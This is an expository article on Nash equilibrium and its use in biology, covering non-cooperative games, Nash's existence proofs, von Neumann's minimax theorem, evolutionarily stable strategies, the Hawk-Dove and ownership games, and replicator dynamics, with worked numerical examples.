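# Nash equilibrium in nature: non-cooperative games as models of competition and predation

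## What is a Nash equilibrium, and what makes a game non-cooperative?

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player in a game, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The concept comes from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies situations where each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. It is named after John Nash, an American mathematician who developed it as a graduate student at Princeton and shared the 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics for it.

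Economists were the first to make heavy use of the Nash equilibrium. Biologists followed after 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to analyse fights between animals. Researchers have since built similar models of competition for food and space and of interactions between predators and prey, with reproductive success as the payoff. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues recalled in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), the edited record of a Nobel seminar, that the move into biology came as a complete surprise to most game theorists. The definition applies whatever the players are, and the small abstract games that Nash himself used are still a good place to learn it.

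### Players, strategies and best responses

Each player in a game has a set of possible courses of action, called pure strategies. Once every player has picked one, each receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the result is for that player. In biology, the payoff is fitness (roughly, the expected number of surviving offspring) or a measurable proxy for it, such as food gained.

A pure strategy can be a whole plan, such as "keep feeding until the predator comes within ten metres, then run". Defining strategies this way resolved an old objection to equilibrium reasoning. *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory* (Myerson, 1999) traces the first precise use of this reasoning to Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 modelled firms that each choose an output given their rivals' output. Critics found it odd that a firm should treat its rival's output as fixed when the rival would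 obviously react. Émile Borel and John von Neumann answered them in the 1920s. If a strategy already includes every reaction a player might make, players can choose their strategies independently without assuming that rivals won't react.

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy. A pure strategy is the special case in which one strategy has probability 1. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, give the examples of an inspector who audits at random and a poker player who sometimes bluffs, and add that the probabilities can also represent the proportions of a population that use each strategy. When players mix, each player's payoff is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

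A best response is a strategy that earns a player its highest payoff against what the others are doing. With that term in hand the definition is short. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called a combination of strategies an equilibrium point when "each player's strategy is optimal against those of the others". In symbols, let s = (s₁, …, sₙ) be a combination of mixed strategies for n players, let pᵢ(s) be the payoff to player i, and let (s; rᵢ) be the same combination with player i's strategy replaced by rᵢ. Then s is an equilibrium if, for every player i,

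pᵢ(s) = max pᵢ(s; rᵢ), where the maximum runs over all of player i's mixed strategies rᵢ.

The left side is player i's current payoff, and the right side is the most it could get by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Holt and Roth turn this into an "announcement test": if all players announced their strategies simultaneously, none would want to reconsider.

The equilibrium condition requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so a player may lose nothing by doing so. In the last of the small examples in Nash's paper, both players get 1 if they choose a and α, and 0 otherwise. The pair (a, α) is an equilibrium. So is (b, β), because a player who switches strategy alone still gets 0. Nash gave (b, β) as an example of instability.

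### The meaning of "non-cooperative"

Nash defined non-cooperative games by the "absence of coalitions", with each participant acting independently and without communication. In a cooperative game, the players may talk and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces what they agree. Nash chose the term "non-cooperative" to mark a contrast with von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book had founded the field. Much of that book deals with which coalitions will form and how their members will divide what they win together. The term misleads many readers because it suggests hostility.

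A game is cooperative or non-cooperative depending on whether an umpire can enforce the players' commitments. In the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded, John Harsanyi, who shared the Nobel prize in economics with Nash, said that only players in a cooperative game can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. On this reading, players in a non-cooperative game can talk as much as they like, but talking is just another move and doesn't bind them.

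The label therefore describes the rules under which the players act and leaves open how they treat one another. Forgó (2004) notes in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* that conflict in the game theorist's sense need not be antagonism, since the participants may have interests in common. Two players can help each other in a non-cooperative game if helping is each player's best response to the other's help, but they cannot rely on a promise that one of them would gain by breaking. Holt and Roth describe an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement, which needs no outside enforcement because keeping to it serves each party as long as the others keep to it too. The non-cooperative case is the natural starting point for animals and plants because they have no outside authority to enforce agreements.

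When agreements can be enforced, a theorist can include the means of enforcement as additional moves in the game. Nash proposed this for human negotiation, so that bargaining could be analyzed by studying equilibrium in a larger non-cooperative game.

### A worked example with three equilibria

Nash's fifth example is small enough to solve by hand, yet it has most of the peculiar features of equilibria. The first player chooses a or b, and the second chooses α or β. Each cell of the table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

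| | Second plays α | Second plays β |
|---|---|---|
| **First plays a** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **First plays b** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Both players want to match, a with α or b with β, because both lose if they don't. But the first player prefers (b, β) and the second prefers (a, α), because each gets a payoff of 2 from its preferred match.

A cell is an equilibrium in pure strategies if neither player would gain by moving out of it alone. At (a, α), the first player would fall from 1 to −4 by switching to b, and the second would fall from 2 to −4 by switching to β, so this cell is an equilibrium. So is (b, β), where the first player would fall from 2 to −1 by switching and the second from 1 to −1. The other two cells are not equilibria. At (a, β), for instance, the first player would gain 3 by switching to b.

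There is also an equilibrium in which both players mix, and we can find it using the indifference rule. Under this rule, every pure strategy that a player uses at an equilibrium must give that player the same payoff, and no unused one can give a higher payoff. This is because the payoff to a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs to the pure strategies in it, so if one had a lower payoff than another, the player could raise the average by dropping it.

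Suppose the second player chooses α with probability y. The first player then expects

- from a: 1·y + (−1)·(1 − y) = 2y − 1
- from b: (−4)·y + 2·(1 − y) = 2 − 6y

The two are equal when 8y = 3, so y = 3/8. Now suppose the first player chooses a with probability x. The second player expects

- from α: 2·x + (−1)·(1 − x) = 3x − 1
- from β: (−4)·x + 1·(1 − x) = 1 − 5x

These are equal when 8x = 2, so x = 1/4. In the third equilibrium, the first player chooses a with probability 1/4 and the second chooses α with probability 3/8.

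The mixed equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of −1/4, well below the payoff at its less preferred pure equilibrium, because the players fail to match in 7 cases out of 16. It is still an equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

The second player's probability of playing α, 3/8, came from the first player's payoffs, and the first player's probability of playing a, 1/4, came from the second's. Suppose the first player's reward at (b, β) rises from 2 to 10. At the mixed equilibrium, the first player still plays a one time in four, rather than playing b more often as one would expect, because its mix has to keep the second player indifferent and the second player's payoffs have not changed. The second player, however, shifts from playing α three times in eight to eleven times in sixteen. Anyone who uses a mixed equilibrium to predict what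 a predator will do therefore needs to know the payoffs of its prey.

If a and b give the first player the same payoff, so does every mixture of them, and the player has no reason to prefer the one-in-four mixture. Harsanyi, in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, observed that this indifference makes mixed equilibria potentially unstable. His answer was that if each player's payoffs fluctuate slightly at random, almost any mixed equilibrium can be interpreted as one in which every player has a single strict best response at each moment. The behaviour then looks random only to someone who cannot see the fluctuations.

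The definition doesn't rank the three equilibria, but people apparently favor one. Nash remarked of this example that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" (a, α), without describing the tests or explaining the result. One plausible reason is caution. A first player who doesn't know what to expect and gives α and β even odds averages 0 from a and −1 from b. A second player who likewise gives a and b even odds averages 1/2 from α and −3/2 from β. The safer choices, a and α, form an equilibrium here because of the particular payoffs, and the concept of equilibrium doesn't guarantee that they will in other games.

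### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. One is matching pennies, a children's game that Axtell uses as an illustration in *The Nash Equilibrium*. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by switching, so the only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. A predator that searches one of two hiding places and prey that must pick one are in much the same position.

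Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. His 1951 proof defines a rule for adjusting any combination of mixed strategies, then shows that the rule must leave at least one combination unchanged.

The rule works as follows. Start from a combination s. For each player i and each of its pure strategies k, work out how much player i would gain by switching entirely to k while the others keep to s. If the switch would bring a loss, count the gain as zero:

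gᵢₖ = max(0, payoff to i from k − payoff to i from its present mix).

Then add each gain to the weight that the strategy already has, and divide by the new total so that the weights again sum to one. If cᵢₖ is the old weight, the new weight is

(cᵢₖ + gᵢₖ) / (1 + sum of all of player i's gains).

Better replies gain weight and the other strategies lose it. In the worked example, suppose both players start with a weight of 1/2 on each strategy. The first player's mix has an expected payoff of −1/2 and a has a payoff of 0, so a has a gain of 1/2 and b has none. The weight on a rises from 1/2 to (1/2 + 1/2)/(1 + 1/2), which is 2/3. The same calculation raises the second player's weight on α from 1/2 to 3/4.

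The rule leaves a combination unchanged exactly when that combination is an equilibrium. At an equilibrium no switch brings a gain, so every gᵢₖ is zero and the combination stays the same. Conversely, if the rule leaves a combination unchanged, each player is using at least one pure strategy that does no better than the player's average, because payoffs cannot all exceed their own average. That strategy has a gain of zero, so its new weight is its old weight divided by one plus the sum of the player's gains. Since its weight has not changed, the sum must be zero, which means that no pure strategy would improve on the present mix. A mixed strategy is an average of pure ones, so no mixed strategy would improve on it either.

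Nash used a theorem from topology to show that an unchanged combination exists. L. E. J. Brouwer had proved early in the twentieth century that any continuous map of a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The same holds for any shape that can be deformed into a ball without tearing. The set of all combinations of mixed strategies is such a shape. In the worked example it is a square, with x along one side and y along the other. The rule is continuous, because a small change in the players' probabilities makes only a small change in their payoffs, and so in the gains and the new weights. By Brouwer's theorem, the rule therefore leaves at least one combination unchanged. The proof needs mixed strategies because with pure strategies alone only the square's four corners remain, and a rule can move four separate points around without leaving any of them in place.

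The first published proof, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), used a different argument. It said that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. Because a combination can have many counters, the proof needed a newer theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, which covers maps from points to sets. The 1951 proof is more elementary and also showed that any finite game has an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries. If two players have the same options and payoffs, for example, there is an equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. This case is especially relevant to biology because rivals of the same species often have the same options and payoffs.

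### What von Neumann had proved for zero-sum games

Nash extended a theorem that von Neumann had published in 1928 for two-player constant-sum games. In these games the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. If that number is zero, the game is zero-sum. Subtracting a fixed amount from a player's payoffs changes none of its best responses, so any constant-sum game can be analyzed as a zero-sum game.

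Forgó illustrates the theorem with a penalty kick in football. The entries below are goals scored out of ten attempts. Left and right mean the same sides for both players. Forgó made up the numbers, but they are not unrealistic.

| | Keeper goes right | Keeper stays in middle | Keeper goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots right** | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| **Kicker shoots to middle** | 8 | 3 | 8 |
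| **Kicker shoots left** | 9 | 8 | 5 |

By always shooting right, the kicker guarantees at least 5 goals in ten, and no other pure strategy guarantees more. The keeper can hold the kicker to 8 by always staying in the middle. The players can close the gap between 5 and 8 by mixing their strategies. If the kicker shoots right and left with probability 5/12 each and to the middle with probability 1/6, the average is about 7.17 goals in ten whatever the keeper does. If the keeper uses the same probabilities, the kicker averages about 7.17 wherever the kicker shoots.

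Von Neumann proved that the gap closes in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Let h(x, y) be the first player's expected payoff when the two use mixed strategies x and y. Then

max over x of [min over y of h(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of h(x, y)].

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. Historians disagree about whether von Neumann used a fixed-point theorem in his 1928 proof. Forgó says he did. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, went through the proof step by step and found no mention of fixed points. Kjeldsen argues that von Neumann saw the connection only later and set it out in a 1937 paper on a growing economy. Kjeldsen reads the proof more closely than Forgó does, and the resulting account is more convincing.

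Nash pointed out that for two-player zero-sum games, the minimax theorem is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium. But von Neumann had stated the theorem in terms of what each player can guarantee against the worst the other can do. Myerson argues that this kept the result from being extended, because the guaranteed values stop matching when there are more players or the payoffs don't sum to zero. Mutual best response still makes sense in those games.

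In a zero-sum game, each player's payoff is the same at every equilibrium, and any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. The wider definition does not guarantee either property, and neither holds in the worked example. If the first player aims for (b, β) while the second aims for (a, α), they end up at (b, α), with payoffs of −4 and −1.

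### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes only that an equilibrium exists. A game may have several equilibria, and the definition alone does not determine which one the players will reach. Myerson recounts Thomas Schelling's 1960 answer for human players, that anything that draws everyone's attention to one equilibrium, such as a custom or a shared history, can be enough to bring it about. A different explanation would be needed for how other species reach one equilibrium rather than another.

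An equilibrium also doesn't have to be good for anyone. In Nash's second example, which has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 1 at (a, α) and both get −1 at (b, β). If only one player chooses b or β, that player gets 10 and the other gets −10. The only equilibrium is (b, β), where each player is doing the best it can against the other, although both would be better off at (a, α).

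Brouwer's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but gives no way to reach it, and reaching it can be very hard in large games. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* describes Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein's result that no method of adjusting strategies from round to round leads players efficiently to even an approximate equilibrium in every game. In some games, players would first have to tell one another nearly everything about their preferences. A game with 100 players and two options each has 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes for every player to rank, while about 2⁵⁹ seconds have passed since the Big Bang.

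That statement applies to the worst cases, and many games of interest have two players and only a few options. Even so, Holt and Roth report that human subjects, who can read the rules, converge quickly on the equilibrium in some laboratory games and stay far from it in others. They also report that people often miss it when they first play a game, even when they settle on it later. Biologists needed a second interpretation of equilibrium, from Nash's unpublished thesis, in which large populations take the place of reasoning individuals.

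## How can organisms that do not reason reach an equilibrium?

Nash's doctoral thesis of 1950 contains two interpretations of equilibrium. In the first, which Nash called "rationalistic and idealizing", rational players who know the whole game work out what the others will do. The second, the "mass-action" interpretation, does not require anyone to reason. In this passage, which Kuhn and colleagues reproduced, Nash dropped the assumption that participants have "the ability and inclination to go through any complex reasoning processes". They need only experience of how well their own options work.

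In the penalty kick, suppose that each kicker and goalkeeper are drawn at random from two large populations. An individual keeper may always make the same choice, as long as the proportions of keepers who go right, go left and stay in the middle hold steady. A kicker is then in the same position as one who faces a single keeper with a mixed strategy. Over many kicks, kickers find out which shots score most often and give up the rest. The shots that remain in use then satisfy the indifference rule, and if the keepers' choices do too, the two populations are at a Nash equilibrium.

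In this argument, Nash assumed that the proportions were steady without showing that they would ever become so. He conceded in his thesis that one could expect only "some sort of approximate equilibrium", since the information, the use people make of it and the frequencies themselves would all be imperfect. Organisms that cannot learn raise a further problem, because something other than experience has to make the better strategies more common.

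Nash never published the passage, and biologists reached the idea independently. Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 prize with Nash and Harsanyi, told the Nobel seminar that Maynard Smith and Price were at first unaware of any connection with Nash's equilibrium. According to Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Maynard Smith answered "Who is Nash?" when someone asked why he never cited Nash.

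### From Lewontin to Maynard Smith and Price

The geneticist Richard Lewontin brought game theory into evolutionary biology in 1961. He modelled evolution as a game between a species and nature, in which a species that kept several genetic types was in effect randomizing against a changing environment. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) explained how this approach differed from his own. Lewontin looked for the strategy that gives a species its best chance of survival under the worst conditions. This implicitly treats selection as acting on whole groups, but a variant that harms its species can still spread if it leaves more offspring than its neighbours. Nature also differs from a player in a game because it gains nothing when a species dies out.

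In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, Hamilton (1967) treated a mother's ratio of sons to daughters as a move in a game against other mothers, and looked for an "unbeatable" strategy, a ratio that no other ratio could beat. The players were individuals of one species, and the payoff was their contribution to later generations.

George Price, an American polymath working in London, wondered why male deer lock antlers and push when they could do far more damage by stabbing a rival in the flank. Biologists usually explained such restraint as good for the species, but Price wanted to know whether it could benefit the individual. *Birth of the first ESS* (2011) recounts that he sent *Nature* a long manuscript called "Antlers, Intraspecific Combat, and Altruism" in August 1968. Maynard Smith refereed it and recommended publication with cuts, but Price set it aside. Maynard Smith took up the subject, credited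 Price in a popular book as someone "better at having ideas than at publishing them", and eventually wrote a paper with him.

"The Logic of Animal Conflict" (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used computer simulations to pit five fighting strategies against one another. The most successful was "Retaliator", which fights with restraint but escalates if its opponent does. This supported Price's point, but less firmly than it seemed, because Gale and Eaves showed in 1975 that the same strategies allow another stable outcome, a mixture of animals that always escalate and "Bullies" that escalate but run from anyone who fights back. Which of the two outcomes evolves depends on how the ancestors behaved, much as custom can determine which of several equilibria people reach.

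Game theory fits animals better than people in one respect. Maynard Smith noted in 1974 that nobody knows how to put money, injury and death on one scale of human preference, whereas for an animal, outcomes such as injury and death can be converted, at least in principle, into effects on reproductive success. He later wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (Maynard Smith, 1989) that "natural selection replaces reason".

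### The evolutionarily stable strategy

Maynard Smith and Price called their solution an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Let u(x, y) be the payoff to an individual with strategy x when its opponent uses y. Suppose that a small fraction ε of the population uses y, the rest use x, and individuals meet at random. The average payoffs are

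W(x) = (1 − ε)·u(x, x) + ε·u(x, y)

W(y) = (1 − ε)·u(y, x) + ε·u(y, y)

When ε is tiny, nearly every opponent uses x, so the terms with u(x, x) and u(y, x) decide the matter unless they are equal. If they are equal, the rare encounters with y decide it. Strategy x is therefore an ESS if, for every other strategy y,

- u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x) (the Nash condition), and
- if u(x, x) = u(y, x), then u(x, y) > u(y, y) (the stability condition).

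The Nash condition means that x is a best response to itself, so every ESS gives a symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which both players use the same strategy. If the equilibrium is strict, meaning that a player who switches to any other strategy y does worse, then u(x, x) is always greater than u(y, x). The stability condition applies only when these payoffs are equal, so x is an ESS.

Neither statement works in reverse. Nash's example of instability, in which players get something only if both choose a, has a Nash equilibrium that is not an ESS. A population where everyone chooses b is at equilibrium, but rare mutants that choose a spread, because two of them get 1 each when they meet, while an animal playing b gets 0 against them. The best-known example of an ESS that is not a strict equilibrium comes from the Hawk-Dove game.

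Selten and the biologist Peter Hammerstein explained that the stability condition is needed because a mutant that only ties with everyone else can still become more common by genetic drift, the random change in frequencies from one generation to the next. The condition ensures that selection then makes the mutant rarer. However, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, pointed out that one can show a strategy to be an ESS only against a specified set of alternatives, so a new kind of behaviour can always upset the result.

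### The Hawk-Dove game

Two animals want the same resource, which is worth V to the winner. A Hawk escalates until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove displays and retreats if the opponent escalates. An injured animal loses C. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so its expected payoff is (V − C)/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the resource. Two Doves do not fight, and each wins half the time.

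With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs to the animal on the left are:

| | Opponent is a Hawk | Opponent is a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

A lone Hawk among Doves gets 2 per contest while the Doves get 1, so Hawks invade. A lone Dove among Hawks gets 0 while they get −1, so Doves invade too. Neither pure strategy is an ESS. If a share x of the population are Hawks, the average payoffs are

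- for a Hawk: (−1)·x + 2·(1 − x) = 2 − 3x
- for a Dove: 0·x + 1·(1 − x) = 1 − x

The two payoffs are equal at x = 1/2. For other values of V and C, the same calculation gives a Hawk share of V/C, as long as the harm from injury (C) is greater than the benefit of winning (V).

At the half-and-half mix every strategy gets 1/2, so all mutants tie and the Nash condition alone cannot keep them out. Now let a mutant play Hawk with some other probability q. Against such mutants, the half-and-half strategy earns more than they earn against one another, by

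(1/2 − q)·(1 − 2q) = (1 − 2q)²/2.

The square is positive unless q = 1/2, so the stability condition holds and the mix is an ESS. The population can reach this mix with equal numbers of pure Hawks and pure Doves, or with individuals that each play Hawk half the time.

Selection lowers the average payoff from 1 in a population of Doves to 1/2 at this equilibrium, because a quarter of all contests are now between Hawks and end in injury. More dangerous weapons would raise the average. If an injury reduced an animal's payoff by 8 instead of 4, only a quarter of the animals would be Hawks, one contest in sixteen would end in injury, and the average payoff would be 3/4. In this model, the danger of meeting another Hawk keeps the proportion of Doves stable.

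In the table, Doves settle contests without losing fitness. Maynard Smith examined this assumption in 1974 with the war of attrition, a model in which two animals display until one gives up, and both lose more fitness the longer they display. No fixed limit on persistence is stable. If everyone gives up after losing the same moderate amount of fitness, a mutant that holds out slightly longer wins every contest. If that amount is more than V/2, contestants lose more than they gain on average, and a mutant that leaves at once does better.

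The ESS is to give up at random at a steady rate, set so that an opponent who waits long enough to lose a further small amount δ has a chance of δ/V of winning V in that time. The expected gain from waiting then always equals the loss, so the average payoff is zero. Together, the contestants lose on average as much as the prize is worth. If Doves had to settle their contests this way, the table's entry for two Doves would fall from 1 to 0, and the equilibrium share of Hawks would rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

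Maynard Smith's model also predicts that contests will vary greatly in length and that a loser will give no sign of its intentions. A 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish found this, at least until near the end of a fight.

### How ownership can settle a contest

The Hawk-Dove game has two other Nash equilibria, in which one animal plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. The contestants cannot reach either one without a cue to which of them should play Hawk. If one always arrives first, however, they can follow the strategy "play Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder", which biologists call Bourgeois.

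Suppose that each animal is the owner in half its contests and that both contestants know who the owner is. In a population of Bourgeois animals, with V = 2 and C = 4 as before, the average payoffs are:

- Bourgeois: 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, for an average of 1
- always Hawk: 2 as owner and −1 as intruder, for an average of 1/2
- always Dove: 1 as owner and 0 as intruder, for an average of 1/2
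- Hawk as intruder and Dove as owner: 1 as owner and −1 as intruder, for an average of 0

Bourgeois does better against itself than any of the other strategies does against it, so it is a strict equilibrium and an ESS. The half-and-half mix is no longer an ESS, because Bourgeois mutants do as well against the mix as any other strategy does, and they do better against one another than the mix does against them. When everyone plays Bourgeois, the average payoff is back to 1, as it is among Doves, and no one gets hurt.

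Ownership in this calculation works like a coin toss that both animals can see, because it neither makes the resource more valuable nor helps the owner to fight. For the same reason, the reverse convention, under which owners always give way, is also an ESS. Maynard Smith and Parker called such differences "uncorrelated" and doubted that any real difference is completely uncorrelated. Owners may know a territory better or have invested more in it, and larger animals usually win fights.

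Even then, a convention in which intruders always escalate and owners always retreat can be stable. Suppose the resource is worth 3 to the owner and 1 to the intruder, and the loss from injury, C, is still 4. An owner that fights back expects (3 − 4)/2, or −1/2, so it does better to retreat. The convention breaks down only if the resource is worth more than C to the owner. Maynard Smith and Parker called this convention a "paradoxical" ESS. They gave a reason not to expect it often, which is that in the war of attrition, a population that began by ignoring the difference between owners and intruders would evolve towards the common-sense rule.

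Geoff Parker had watched dung flies fight over females, and the contestants clearly differed. In a history written with Grodwohl half a century later, he accepts the proof for Hawk-Dove contests but finds arbitrary conventions unlikely in nature. He and Dan Rubenstein had shown that such conventions cannot settle a war of attrition if the animals judge the payoffs accurately. Maynard Smith took the opposite view in 1989. He accepted that owners sometimes value the resource more, but thought this usually irrelevant because ownership would settle the contest anyway.

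The model also depends on each animal being sometimes the owner and sometimes the intruder. An intruder that retreats may still become an owner later. One that will never own anything has little to lose by fighting, because an injury would deprive it of few future offspring. A convention under which the same individuals always lose is therefore hard to sustain when breeding depends on winning.

### The replicator equation

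An ESS resists invasion once established, but its definition doesn't explain how a population reaches it. After Peter Taylor heard Maynard Smith lecture in Canada, he and Leo Jonker, both mathematicians, explained this in 1978 by connecting payoffs to growth rates.

Suppose each animal breeds true, so that Hawks have Hawk offspring and Doves have Dove offspring. Let nᵢ be the number of animals with strategy i and fᵢ their average payoff, and let every type have the same background growth rate K. Then

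dnᵢ/dt = nᵢ·(K + fᵢ).

The whole population grows at the rate K + f̄, where f̄ is the average payoff across all its members. The share of type i is xᵢ = nᵢ/(total number), and the growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the top minus that of the bottom. K cancels, leaving the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ·(fᵢ − f̄).

A strategy gains ground when it does better than average. With two strategies, fᵢ − f̄ for Hawks is (1 − x) times the difference between the Hawk and Dove payoffs, which is (2 − 3x) − (1 − x) = 1 − 2x. So for the Hawk-Dove game

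dx/dt = x·(1 − x)·(1 − 2x).

The right side is positive when x is between 0 and 1/2, and negative when x is between 1/2 and 1. Hawks increase when they are in the minority and decrease when they are in the majority. This equation can be solved exactly. If Hawks start at 10 per cent, then

(1 − 2x)² = 1/(1 + 0.5625·eᵗ),

which puts them at 28 per cent at time 2, 41 per cent at time 4, 47 per cent at time 6 and 49 per cent at time 8. (One unit of time is how long a payoff advantage of 1 takes to multiply the ratio of two types by about 2.7.) A population that starts with 90 per cent Hawks approaches 1/2 from above at the same pace.

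Hawks spread because they are the fitter type, but as their share of the population, x, rises from 10 per cent towards half, the average payoff, 1 − 2x², falls from 0.98 towards 0.5.

### Rest points, stable points and Nash equilibria

A rest point is a state in which the shares of all the strategies stay constant. The Hawk-Dove equation has rest points at x = 0, 1/2 and 1, but only the one in the middle is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. A population of Doves stays as it is merely because it contains no Hawks to multiply. The following links hold for the replicator equation in general:

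- Every symmetric Nash equilibrium is a rest point, because all the strategies in use have the same payoff.
- A rest point at which every strategy is present is a Nash equilibrium.
- If a population starts with every strategy present and its shares settle down, they settle at a Nash equilibrium.
- A stable rest point, one where small disturbances stay small, is a Nash equilibrium.
- An ESS draws in every population that starts close enough to it.

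The economist Jörgen Weibull presented the middle three to the Nobel seminar for a wide class of processes in which successful strategies spread by imitation or inheritance. Suppose the shares settled at a point that was not a Nash equilibrium. Some strategy would then earn more than the average there, and its share would keep growing by at least some fixed percentage per unit of time. That share would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible, so the population cannot have settled at that point.

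This is the biological counterpart of Nash's mass-action argument, and it is also conditional. If a population settles, it will settle at an equilibrium, provided that no strategy was missing from the start. In nature, mutation supplies missing strategies, so a population of all Doves would not remain unchanged for long.

### What the equation leaves out

Sexual reproduction doesn't reliably pass a strategy from parents to offspring. If the best strategy requires two different versions of a gene, one from each parent, two parents that both use it will pass it to only half their offspring. In the 1960s, geneticists discovered a more serious difficulty in models with two genes. Because sexual reproduction keeps breaking up successful combinations of genes, average fitness can fall over time even when an animal's fitness doesn't depend on what others do, and a population can settle at a point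 that isn't a Nash equilibrium. Lewontin eventually turned against evolutionary game theory for reasons like these. Ilan Eshel, working in Lewontin's laboratory, had found that ESS predictions "rarely" matched stable equilibria in genetic systems.

Hammerstein and Selten replied with what Hammerstein called the streetcar theory. A population stays for a while at whatever behaviour its present genes allow, like a streetcar at a stop, until new mutations move it on. The two proved that in a standard two-gene model only a Nash equilibrium can be the terminus, the point from which no further mutation can shift behaviour. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a population ever reaches the terminus, and at any given time a real one may be at an earlier stop. Still, it makes the equilibrium a reasonable first guess for a trait that has had a long time to evolve. Maynard Smith defended the method on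 these grounds, and wrote to a sceptical colleague in 1985 that we are "never going to know the detailed genetics of animal behaviour".

A more recent criticism concerns K, the background growth rate. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, asked what happens when types would grow at different rates even without the game. They started from the standard ecological equations for interacting populations, and for two types with background rates r₁ and r₂ and total number N they obtained

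dx₁/dt = N·x₁·x₂·[(r₁ − r₂)/N + f₁ − f₂].

If r₁ = r₂, the game alone determines the outcome and N affects only the speed. If the rates differ and the population is limited in size, predicting the types' shares requires tracking their numbers too. A type with the lower payoff in every comparison may survive because it breeds faster for reasons outside the game. Hawks and Doves of the same species may differ little in these rates, but assuming equal rates is riskier for microbes or tumour cells, to which researchers now often apply the same equation.

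### Rock-paper-scissors and populations that never settle

Even when every assumption behind the replicator equation holds, the shares may not settle. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and let r, p and s be the shares of the three types. Rock's average payoff is s − p, paper's is r − s and scissors' is p − r. Every win is someone else's loss, so the population average is zero, and the replicator equation becomes

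dr/dt = r·(s − p), dp/dt = p·(r − s), ds/dt = s·(p − r).

The only Nash equilibrium is one third of each. A population that starts anywhere else never reaches it, because the product r·p·s stays constant. The product's growth rate is the sum of the three separate growth rates, (s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r), which is zero. The product is 1/27 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else.

The population cycles instead. If it starts with half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors, the product of the three shares is 1/32. Paper increases at the expense of rock, then scissors at the expense of paper, then rock at the expense of scissors, and each type's share swings between 19 and 50 per cent indefinitely. The equilibrium is only weakly stable: after a small disturbance the population stays close to the equal mix, circling it without returning to it. The equal mix isn't an ESS either,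 because any mutant does exactly as well as the mix does, both against the mix and against the mutant itself.

The population circles endlessly only if wins and losses are exactly equal in size. If a win is worth 2 and a loss −1, the product rises until it reaches its maximum, so the population spirals in to the equilibrium, which is now an ESS. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −2, the population spirals outwards, and each type in turn nearly takes over and then nearly dies out. The equal mix is still the only Nash equilibrium, but selection drives the population away from it. Even when wins and losses are equal, the circles widen if generations are separate, because a population that breeds all at once overshoots slightly each time.

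The product rises for the same reason that any ESS attracts populations near it. If the ESS uses strategy i with probability pᵢ, and xᵢ is the share of the population using that strategy, the sum of pᵢ·ln xᵢ is highest when the shares match the ESS. This sum changes at a rate equal to the payoff of the ESS against the current population minus the population's average payoff. Close to an ESS this difference is always positive, so the sum keeps rising.

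With three or more strategies, however, a point can attract nearby populations without being an ESS. In this game the payoffs go to the strategy on the left:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| **B** | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| **C** | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When all three strategies are equally common, each earns 2/3. The equal mix fails the stability condition, because A gets 0 against itself and the mix gets only −4/3 against A. Yet a population close to equal shares spirals back to them. If A becomes more common, it keeps increasing at first, but B does worse against A than C does, so C becomes more common than B. A then declines because it does badly against C. The ESS test does not account for this shift from B to C because it treats the mix as a single strategy with fixed proportions.

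Maynard Smith knew in 1974 that a game with three strategies may have no ESS, and reported a computer simulation of one that cycled without reaching equilibrium. At that time, every game devised to model a real biological process had an ESS. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a natural candidate for rock-paper-scissors that biologists have since found in the side-blotched lizard, whose males come in three colours with three ways of getting mates.

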